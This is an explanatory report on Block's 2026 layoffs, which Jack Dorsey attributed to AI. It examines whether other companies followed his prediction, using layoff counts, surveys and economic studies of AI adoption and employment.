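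Rehiring could also have been evidence about AI's role. By mid-March, Block had brought back about four people in engineering, recruiting and other departments, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of them said the company had blamed their layoff on a "clerical error". Four people are about 0.1% of those laid off, so there was no general reversal. But this doesn't show that AI took over the work, because a company can also avoid rehiring by dropping projects or giving the remaining staff more work, as Ahuja expected.

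The November cuts provide little evidence about whether AI caused the February cuts. Block mentioned "better tools" to those employees but didn't name AI. If Dorsey had cited AI in February mainly to impress investors, he would have had a similar reason to cite it in November.

### AI washing at other companies

Two weeks before Block's announcement, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that companies would blame AI for layoffs unrelated to it, Gizmodo reported. Altman sells AI, so he has an interest in persuading people that it isn't destroying jobs. But Angelo cited research by Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, that similarly found many layoffs blamed on AI reflected past overhiring.

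A survey of executives published in the Harvard Business Review is more relevant to Block. It found that companies that blamed AI for layoffs had almost always cut jobs in anticipation of large efficiency gains that had not yet arrived, according to a summary on Slashdot. Dorsey described something similar. AI had not yet replaced anyone's work at these companies, but if the executives believed their forecasts, it was still the reason they cut jobs.

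Critics sometimes cited figures that can't support their argument. Gizmodo noted that employers had attributed less than 1% of job losses in 2025 to AI, and treated this as a sign of AI washing. But if companies rarely blamed AI, they can't often have blamed it falsely. The figure shows that AI was an uncommon explanation that year, though that could change quickly.

Entrepreneur cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating 5,000 to 10,000 American jobs a month, and mistakenly concluded that this was hardly enough to justify Block's cuts. An average for the whole economy can't show why one company laid people off. On that estimate, AI would eliminate 60,000 to 120,000 jobs a year, and a single company could easily account for 4,000 of them.

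### What Block had to disclose

American law does little to make companies explain layoffs. Employers use WARN notices to tell workers and officials when and where they will cut jobs, and generally need to justify themselves only if they give less than 60 days' notice. The Indiana Department of Workforce Development's *Block Inc WARN*, the published details of a notice Block filed in 2024, covers the number of layoffs, the positions, union membership and whether an emergency was responsible, but doesn't mention AI. Since March 2025, however, New York has asked employers on its WARN form whether automation, including AI, contributed to a layoff. WARNTracker shows no New York notice from Block.

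In Britain, an employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one establishment must give employees' representatives its reasons in writing. Any British staff who went through consultation may therefore have seen a fuller explanation than Block gave the public, but employers don't have to publish those written reasons.

Investors have somewhat more protection. Block filed its 8-K under a rule on the costs of closing or reorganising parts of a business. The rule requires a company to describe its plan, including the "facts and circumstances" that led to it. Block's explanation was its general sentence about matching its structure to its operating model and strategy. The rule evidently allows a company to leave AI out of this explanation even when its letter to shareholders puts AI at the centre.

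Securities fraud law, which prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, also applies to the letter. Dorsey's claim that Block was already seeing smaller teams do more was a statement of fact, and Block could support it with at least its figure for code per engineer. His prediction that most companies would follow was an opinion, which is much harder to challenge if he believed it. Shareholders who sued would also have to show that a false statement had cost them money, and Block's shares rose after the announcement.

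In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Regulators could check whether those systems existed, but they would find it much harder to prove that a chief executive had cut jobs for reasons other than the ones he gave, especially when he had several reasons. No American rule requires a company to estimate how many of its job cuts were due to AI, and Block has never published one.

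## Have most companies followed, as Dorsey predicted?

By early December 2026, most companies had not followed Block. American employers blamed AI for more than two and a half times as many job cuts as a year earlier, but none of the best-known cuts came close to 40% of a company's staff. Dorsey's prediction still had almost three months to run. It could come true only if reorganising work around AI counts as following Block, even when nobody loses a job.

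### What Dorsey predicted

In Block's February letter, Dorsey wrote that he expected the majority of companies to "reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes" within the next year. That year ends on 26 February 2027.

Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the "conclusion" that a much smaller team with AI tools can do more work and do it better, and that they would make "structural changes" in response. A chief executive who agrees with him but changes nothing would fulfil only the first part of the prediction.

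Dorsey did not define "similar", which leaves at least three readings.

| Reading | What most companies would have to do | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Cut about 40% of their staff because of AI | Headcounts before and after, with the companies' reasons |
| Middle | Make at least one job cut that they attribute to AI | A representative survey about cuts already made |
| Loose | Reorganise teams, management or jobs around AI, with or without layoffs | A representative survey about reporting lines, team sizes and duties |

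The letter's wording best fits a reading between the strict and middle ones. "Similar" doesn't have to mean cutting the same percentage of jobs. But Dorsey had just written about "a significantly smaller team", so a company that reorganised and kept everyone would not have reached his conclusion.

The answer also depends on which companies count. Most American companies have fewer than ten employees, and a café with six employees can't remove a layer of managers. Dorsey was writing to investors and probably had larger companies in mind.

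### Companies that cut jobs and cited AI

Several large companies have made or announced cuts since February that they or the press linked to AI.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Size of the cut | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | February | over 4,000 jobs, about 41% of staff | AI tools let a smaller team do more |
| Meta | spring | 8,000 jobs, about 10% of staff | to offset spending on AI |
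| Coinbase | by early May | 14% of staff | disputed |
| PayPal | by August | about 20% of staff | disputed |
| Procter & Gamble | November | 20% to 30% of product-supply staff by 2030 | AI among several reasons |

Meta cut about twice as many jobs as Block, but from a far larger workforce and for a different reason. According to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026*, Meta was cutting jobs to help pay for AI and might move another 7,000 people into AI-related work. A company can cut jobs to fund AI before AI has saved it any labour.

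PayPal's cut came closest to Block's in scale. At 20% of staff, it was about half Block's percentage and would be nearly 5,000 people based on PayPal's 2024 headcount. A cut by a close rival fits Anton Korinek's warning about competitive pressure, but PayPal's slower growth also gave it an ordinary reason to save money. *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story*, a TechRadar opinion piece on layoffs at PayPal, Coinbase and Block, argued that talk of AI was hiding deeper structural problems in financial technology.

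Unlike Dorsey's single cut, Procter & Gamble's plan covers one part of the company and takes about four years, so the company may be able to move some people to other work or not replace those who leave.

The insurer Allstate also named AI as a factor in its cuts in November. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists Snap and the software company Atlassian, along with Block, among the technology companies that blamed AI for large layoffs this year. Abdullahi's *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (2026) names Robinhood, Walmart and Oracle, along with Meta, as leading the year's AI-driven cuts.

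Block's example is not among the reported reasons for these cuts. Executives may have studied Block without saying so, but there is no public evidence that its example led any of these companies to cut jobs.

### The monthly count of AI job cuts

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced. Its latest report, published on 3 December, gave a total of 75,321 for November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, in *Challenger Report*). Employers cited AI for 20,992 of those cuts, or 28% (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

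| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | about 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
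| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The totals up to June and June's AI figure come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* gives the AI figure for March, CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives April's, and the exchange operator CME Group gives May's. The figures for July to September are differences between running totals. January's AI figure is based on the 7% share that Econbrowser (2026) reported, and February's is the half-year total minus the other five months' figures.

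If Challenger included Block's cuts in its February count of layoffs attributed to AI, they made up most of that month's total. The large increase came afterwards. The timing doesn't show that other companies were copying Block, because much better AI models also came out in February.

The increase did not last, either. Employers cited AI for 31% of announced cuts from March to June, but for 6% from August to October, slightly less than in January.

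Procter & Gamble's plan probably explains much of November's jump. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced 15,790, up from 1,380. If Challenger counted the whole plan at once, November's figure includes jobs that won't disappear until 2030. Companies outside the technology industry also cited AI that month. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

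Announced job cuts fell 41% from the first 11 months of 2025, while AI's share of them rose. The total fell mostly because the federal government had cut almost 300,000 jobs in 2025, but cuts outside government also fell by more than a fifth. If most companies had been restructuring as Block did, the total should have risen sharply.

### Why the count depends on what employers say

Challenger's researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025). They record the reason an employer gives and don't check whether it is true, as the trade publication Human Resources Director noted in its October article *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

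They also seem to count each cut under a single reason. In the June report, the cuts listed under 24 reasons add up exactly to the total of 443,604. If a company has several reasons, all its cuts are counted under one of them. Block's cuts would count entirely as AI cuts, although by its own figures AI had replaced well under half of the lost work. The method can also miss AI's effects. In the first half of 2026, employers gave "restructuring" as the reason for 54,661 cuts, and some of those companies were probably reorganising around AI.

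Changes in wording make the growth in cuts attributed to AI look larger than it was. Challenger counts automation separately, under "technological update". In the first half of 2025, employers blamed technology for about 20,000 cuts but mentioned AI for only 75 of them. In the first half of 2026, they cited AI for 101,743 and a technological update for 1,353. Cuts attributed to AI alone rose more than a thousandfold, while the combined total rose about fivefold.

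Announced job cuts also don't always lead to layoffs. CME Group warns that they can include vacant posts, can take months and may never happen. Peter Cappelli, who studies management at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that companies have a history of announcing layoffs they don't carry out. He said investors noticed this a few decades ago, and share prices stopped rising when companies announced layoffs.

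Layoff announcements also miss some jobs lost to AI, because a company that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave never announces a cut. In *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the think tank FAI pointed out that companies have reasons both to exaggerate AI's part in layoffs and to play it down, and that a count of lost jobs leaves out any that AI creates.

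Other trackers get different totals because they use different rules. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025, updated October 2026) puts the number of people affected in 2026 at more than 170,000. Challenger had counted about 120,000 by the end of September. Duarte's list also includes cuts attributed to automation, and probably jobs outside the United States.

### What executives have done and what they expect

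In surveys, executives asked how AI has already affected their staffing gave very different answers from those asked how they think it will.

Angelo cited a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that AI had not yet had any major effect on their companies' operations. In August, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that more than 90% of executives said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many said the same of productivity. The results are so similar that both articles may describe the same survey. If so, the executives answered before Block's announcement, and their answers can't show what companies did afterwards.

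Expectations are much higher. In a survey by Mercer, a human resources consultancy, 99% of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years, according to IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026). Taken at face value, this result means nearly all of them share at least part of Dorsey's conclusion. But even a 1% reduction would count, and the two-year period ends in mid-2028, more than a year after his deadline.

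A November poll by ResumeTemplates.com, taken closer to the deadline, found that 56% of American managers expected their employers to cut staff in early 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). Only 21% called the cuts definite, and the other 35% called them probable. The figure covers layoffs for any reason, and many managers don't know their company's plans, so the poll doesn't show that 56% of companies will follow Block.

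A chief executive who has cut nobody so far can still honestly expect to need fewer people in two years, especially while AI tools are improving quickly. But Dorsey's prediction is correct only if companies have made the changes by February.

### Companies that brought people back

A company that cuts too early may have to hire again. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish company that, like Afterpay, lets customers pay in instalments. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It had largely stopped hiring, and its staff shrank by about 40% in two years, mostly through attrition. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again.

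Klarna only partly changed course, since it kept using the AI assistant and did not go back to its old size. Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller but more complete reversal in August 2025, when it withdrew 45 customer service redundancies it had announced after introducing an AI voice system.

Both companies had trouble with customer service, where a poor answer reaches the customer directly. Block's November cuts also affected customer operations. Klarna took more than a year to admit its problem publicly, and most of the AI-related cuts of 2026 are more recent than that. The lack of widespread rehiring so far is therefore weak evidence that those cuts were right.

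### What Dorsey and Ahuja have said since

Dorsey has continued to recommend Block's approach. In August he said that other businesses could replicate it, Adams reported. This is a weaker claim than his February prediction, because companies that could copy Block may choose not to. Since the launch of Builderlab, he has also had a commercial interest in other companies copying Block.

Dorsey has also given more emphasis to his argument against layers of management, which Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) gave on 5 December as his reason for the layoffs. If the main aim is to have fewer layers, a company could make a "similar structural change" by removing a level of management and cutting far less than 40% of its staff.

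In October, nearly eight months into the year Dorsey had allowed, Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, described a much earlier stage of change than he had predicted. She told a conference that she expected more companies to list AI agents on their organisation charts, with employees responsible for training them. She had "already heard about a couple companies doing this, so we're on the frontier", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*. She was speaking only about this one change, however.

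### How the prediction stood in December 2026

On the strict reading, the prediction has failed. The United States has about 160 million workers. If companies employing half of them each cut 40% of their staff, 32 million people would lose their jobs. Employers had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts by the end of November, less than 0.5% of that number. Even if Challenger missed nine out of ten AI-related cuts, the total would be only about 1.4 million. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

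**On the middle reading, Dorsey's prediction is almost certainly false for companies in general.** If the average employer that cited AI cut only ten jobs, Challenger's total would come from about 14,000 companies, out of roughly six million in the United States that have employees. The true number is probably higher because small companies rarely announce layoffs, but a majority would require more than 200 times as many companies.

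The answer is less certain for large companies, but it is very unlikely that half of the S&P 500 had announced even one job cut as AI-related. Spread evenly, 142,393 cuts would come to 567 at each of 251 companies, a majority of the index, but the cuts were far from evenly spread. Meta alone made 8,000, and all employers together cited AI for fewer than 9,000 in the three months to October. Other companies may announce AI-related cuts early in 2027, since layoffs are often announced in January. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that employment data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

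**On the loose reading, it is still unclear whether most companies have followed.** Angelo reported that in 2025 nearly two thirds of companies in a McKinsey study had yet to use AI on a large scale, so a majority could have followed only by moving quickly. Many have made some changes since. Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare, told the October conference that AI agents had become "an extension of our team" and that thousands of employees could now build software. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm described a large company where AI answers employees' questions about benefits and the staff handbook, giving the human resources team more time to talk to people about their careers.

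If changes like these count, most large companies may follow Block by Dorsey's deadline. But the company in Challenger's example reassigned its human resources staff, while Block told more than 4,000 people to leave.

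## Do firms that adopt AI employ fewer people?

On average, firms that adopted AI before 2026 did not employ fewer people than similar firms that had not adopted it. But employers have hired fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does well, and AI seems to be one cause of the decline among young programmers. Most of this evidence is older than the AI models that Dorsey credited for Block's cuts.

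### The European Central Bank's survey of firms

On 4 March 2026, six days after Block's announcement, the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by two of its economists, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), on AI and hiring in Europe. The post mentioned job cuts at Amazon and Target that had been linked to AI, but not those at Block. eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now* contrasted their findings with the fears that Citrini Research's slump scenario had raised the week before.

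The data came from a regular ECB survey that asks firms in 12 euro area countries about their finances. About 5,000 firms reported whether they had invested in AI (second quarter of 2025) and whether their employees used it (fourth quarter). According to the ECB (2026), the survey's broad definition of AI included chatbots and other generative tools, predictive tools such as image recognition, and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats routine clerical steps.

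Two thirds of the firms used AI, including almost 90% of those with at least 250 employees, but only a quarter had invested in it. Lebastard and Sondermann then compared firms of similar size, age, sector and country, with similar recent changes in sales, profits and investment.

| Firms | Hiring compared with other firms |
|---|---|
| All AI users | no significant difference |
| Heavy users of AI | about 4% more likely to add staff |
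| Investors in AI | nearly 2% more likely to add staff |
| Firms using AI to cut labour costs | less likely to add staff, more likely to lay people off |

The 4% is a difference in the probability of adding staff, not in how fast workforces grew. If 20% of comparable firms added staff in a quarter, about 24% of heavy users would have.

The positive effect on employment came from small firms, while AI made no difference to employment at large ones. The firms that grew were mainly using AI for research and new products. Only 15% of firms using AI gave lower labour costs as a reason, too few to change the average. Block expected large payroll savings, so it is more like that 15% than the small firms that were hiring.

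In June the ECB reported that only 7% of euro area firms used AI intensively. If Lebastard and Sondermann defined heavy use the same way, their 4% figure is based on fewer than 400 firms.

### What the comparison can't show

A firm that is growing quickly may hire people and buy AI tools in the same year, without the tools causing the hiring. Lebastard and Sondermann allowed for this by comparing firms with similar sales growth, but they couldn't adjust for some other differences, such as better management. Their comparison also leaves out any jobs that firms added because AI helped them sell more.

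*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows that simply comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can be badly misleading. It covers 5,414 large firms, some of which bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the buyers' hiring of technical staff fell by 10.1% relative to firms that never bought Copilot, while the number of technical staff they employed rose by 6.7%. Neither figure measures Copilot's effect, though the first could be used to argue that AI destroys jobs and the second that it creates them. The buyers had hired unusually many people in 2021. Their hiring then returned to normal, but the people they had taken on stayed.

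An average can also hide a very large cut. Suppose ten firms use AI and ten don't, and each starts with 100 employees:

| Invented example | Change per firm | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nine AI users | +8 people | +8% |
| One AI user | –50 people | –50% |
| All ten AI users | +2.2 people | +2.2% |
| Ten firms without AI | +1 person | +1% |

The AI users grew more than twice as fast on average, although one of them halved its staff. If that firm had cut 500 of 1,000 employees, the average growth per firm would still be 2.2%, but the AI users together would employ 428 (23%) fewer people. The ECB's survey asked firms whether their workforce had grown, shrunk or stayed the same, so it counted a firm that halved its staff the same as one that lost a single person.

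Lebastard and Sondermann also found that, for the following year, firms already using AI had much the same hiring plans as others, while firms planning to invest in AI were more likely to expect growth. Plans can change quickly, though. Block was still advertising jobs less than three weeks before it announced its cuts. German firms were more pessimistic over a longer period, with more than a quarter expecting AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to Ifo Institute research reported by RTÉ.

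### Why AI can raise or lower employment

AI affects a firm's need for workers in three main ways. It replaces people in some tasks, creates new tasks, and makes the firm's products cheaper, which can raise sales. The total effect depends on how large each of these effects is.

If AI cuts the labour an accounting firm needs for each job by 20%, the firm must sell 25% more work to keep all its staff busy. If wages make up half its costs, and it passes the whole saving on to customers, its prices fall by 10% (ignoring the cost of the AI). So the firm keeps everyone only if a 10% price cut brings in 25% more business.

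An accounting firm that adopts AI might employ more people if it takes customers from its rivals, but then the rivals need fewer accountants. The industry can grow only if customers buy more in total. They might buy more financial advice at a lower price, but hardly any company would want a second annual audit just because audits became cheaper. Studies of individual firms can make AI look better for employment than it is, because the adopters' figures don't include jobs lost at competitors.

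In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of 26,104 Europeans who use computers at work, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar colleagues to report that tasks had disappeared and 10 points more likely to report new ones. These figures don't include the hours each task took, so it is unclear from them whether total work rose or fell.

The Danish study *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) gives examples of the new tasks AI creates, such as checking AI output, fitting AI tools into existing work and writing rules for their use. About 17% of chatbot users reported new tasks when their employers actively supported AI, compared with 8% when employers did nothing. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. When staff do this, a firm gets more work done but has no immediate reason to employ fewer people.

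Executives expect AI to reduce employment slightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the four-country survey of executives, found that AI had had almost no effect on firms so far. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected higher output to absorb a little more than half of the productivity gain. Block cut about 41% of its jobs at once, nearly 60 times the average reduction these executives expected over three years.

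### European studies of cause and effect

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, and tried to correct for the possibility that successful firms may be quicker to adopt AI. They predicted each European firm's adoption from how widely similar American firms had adopted AI. A good year at an Italian furniture maker can lead it to buy AI, but can't change how many American furniture makers did so, which means that differences in predicted adoption are less likely to reflect the European firm's own success.

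Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. They attributed the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and software. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, and firms needed to spend on data, software and training to get the full benefit.

The method fails if something else affects an industry on both sides of the Atlantic. If demand for medical devices rises everywhere, device makers in both places may adopt AI and hire people, and the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include that hiring. The study still provides stronger evidence than the ECB's survey does that adopting AI doesn't usually shrink a firm's workforce in the short run. Aldasoro and colleagues considered the longer-term effects uncertain.

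### What Danish records show

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, accountants, customer support staff and office clerks. They linked the answers to official Danish records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots.

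The chatbot users' pay and hours did not change by more than 2% on average, and neither did total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or believed they saved more than an hour a day. Hardly anyone in either group thought AI had affected their pay. *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, had ruled out effects above 1%, so the newer estimate allows for a slightly larger effect.

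In Denmark, as in the United States, the number of young people in several of these occupations had fallen. But their share of jobs fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that even on the least favourable reading of their data, workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for less than a quarter of the fall in young people's share of jobs (about 0.14 of 0.6 percentage points, from a starting share of about 8%). They suggested that the state of the economy might explain the rest, or that some employers had stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. In the second case AI would still be responsible, but comparing adopters with other workplaces would not show its effect.

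### How much a finding of "no effect" rules out

Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (November 2026) challenged studies that find AI has no effect on employment. They argue that people still use AI for so little of their work that job losses would be hard to detect even if they were severe relative to the time saved.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of all hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, employment would have fallen by about 2% at most. Meng and Chen reran a well-known comparison between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using the US government's household survey up to early 2026. Employment had grown by about 1% more in the more exposed occupations, but the estimate's uncertainty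 range was from about 5% less to 8% more. The data were therefore consistent both with AI having eliminated no jobs and with employers having cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved.

Meng and Chen offered no evidence that AI has caused hidden layoffs, and they chose some of their methods after seeing the results. Their point applies less to the Danish study, which is more precise. By their rough calculation, if only young people lost jobs, the Danish figures would rule out losses equivalent to more than about a third of the time AI saved.

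### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most worrying American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records on 3.5 million to 5 million workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five equal groups. The August 2026 update has figures up to June:

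| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about –11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

Young people's employment in the exposed jobs now stands at 89% of its old level. If it had also grown by 10%, it would stand at 110%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been. Older workers in the same jobs had no comparable shortfall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

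Employers had hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, rather than dismissing them at a higher rate. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask AI to do a task for them. Employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work. High interest rates and remote work do not easily explain that pattern, and the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computing jobs.

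There is good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so anything else that hurts new graduates would look like an effect of AI. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education halved that to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and working from home reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer clearly different from zero. But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is best at the knowledge that people learn at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

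Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) described the figures as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update.

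Government data show a similar but smaller decline. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen 12.4% relative to others by mid-2025, as Meng and Chen reported. Tucker attributed up to a quarter of the fall to monetary policy. Meng and Chen also found similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when language models could not have been the cause. Young office workers may suffer more than others whenever firms hire less.

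An ECB study of American workers of all ages found a larger gap. Between 2019 and 2025, employment in occupations at high risk of replacement by AI grew about 15 percentage points less than in low-risk occupations, according to figures reported by Allwork.Space. But that period includes three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain the whole gap. *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026) found no matching gap in wages.

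### Evidence from software contracts

Raymond and Dillon's main result is the best evidence that adopting AI can itself reduce hiring. They studied 5,414 firms that already stored their code on GitHub and had fixed dates for reviewing their contracts with it. GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. A firm with a review that spring could easily consider Copilot then, while one with a later review would have had to arrange a separate purchase. The firms had set their review dates before Copilot existed, so the dates had little to do with how fast each firm was growing.

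A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than a firm still waiting for a review, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. Only about one firm in five had bought Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it was a 29% drop, which would take the average firm from 55 technical hires a quarter to about 39.

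The firms that adopted AI did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff did not change measurably within the year. They hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, while their hiring of experienced engineers held steady. But they chose people with more experience and more advanced degrees.

General budget cuts at the time of the contract reviews probably don't explain the result, because reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that junior hiring fell 40% is unlikely to help Microsoft sell it.

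Copilot explains only part of the slump in technical hiring. Hiring also slowed at firms that never bought it, from 2.7% of staff a month at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimated that wider changes, rather than Copilot, caused at least half of the slump. Some of the junior engineers who were turned away may have found work at smaller companies instead.

This result is hard to reconcile with the Danish one, since Humlum and Vestergaard also studied software developers and found no change in hiring at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. How heavily workers used the tools may explain some of the difference. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study usually bought Copilot for most of their technical staff, and it ran inside their code editors. In Denmark, only 28% of workers used a chatbot every day, even at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them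 and trained people to use them. The Danish figures for single occupations are also imprecise, and the Copilot data run six months longer.

Together the two studies suggest that AI first reduces hiring where firms use it heavily for a job's main task. Block's layoffs don't fit this pattern, because the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study hired fewer newcomers and kept their existing staff.

### The latest labour figures

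The US government doesn't divide its monthly job figures by exposure to AI, so ADP's June numbers are a better guide to exposed occupations than the latest national report. That report, published on 4 December, showed that the country lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

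Low unemployment is weaker evidence against job losses from AI than it looks, because the government counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The American labour force shrank by about 1 million over the year (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Some economists attribute the decline to ageing and lower immigration, but graduates who give up looking for a first job would also lower the unemployment rate.

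Insurance is worth watching because much of the work is paperwork. Employment in the industry has fallen for 13 months in a row, and insurers announced a record number of job cuts in November. The monthly figures don't measure how much of this is due to AI.

Recent European figures cover AI use better than its effect on jobs. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 44% of workers in an ECB survey used AI at work at least weekly and about 18% used it daily. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reported that in June, 56% of those who used AI at work said they completed more work. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting its output. The Danish records are the most detailed European evidence on employment in exposed occupations, but they end in December 2024.

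### What changed as AI agents improved in 2026

Nobody has yet repeated most of these studies with data from after AI agents improved. The ECB's survey of firms ended in 2025. Raymond and Dillon's data stop in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested lines of code and answered questions. Two months later, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, for large companies.

The ADP figures are the main exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their findings with data to July 2025, when the shortfall for young workers was 15% by the measure they now use. By June 2026 it was 19%. The gap widened more slowly after July 2025, by slightly more than a third of a percentage point a month, compared with nearly half a point before. Older workers in exposed jobs still had no comparable shortfall.

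Better agents are unlikely to have made a large difference by June. The models Dorsey credited came out in February, and big companies are slow to buy software. In Raymond and Dillon's study, a contract review had raised the share of firms using Copilot by only 9 percentage points after six months and 19 points after a year. If firms adopt agents at a similar pace, much of the effect of the early 2026 models would not appear in employment data until 2027.

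The effect of agents may also be larger than Copilot's, because an agent can do more of an experienced engineer's job. Raymond and Dillon's method could test this, since companies often buy new AI tools at the same scheduled contract reviews. A larger effect could show up as a rise in layoffs. Raymond and Dillon found no measurable rise from Copilot, while Block, which relied on agents, cut about two fifths of its staff in one round.
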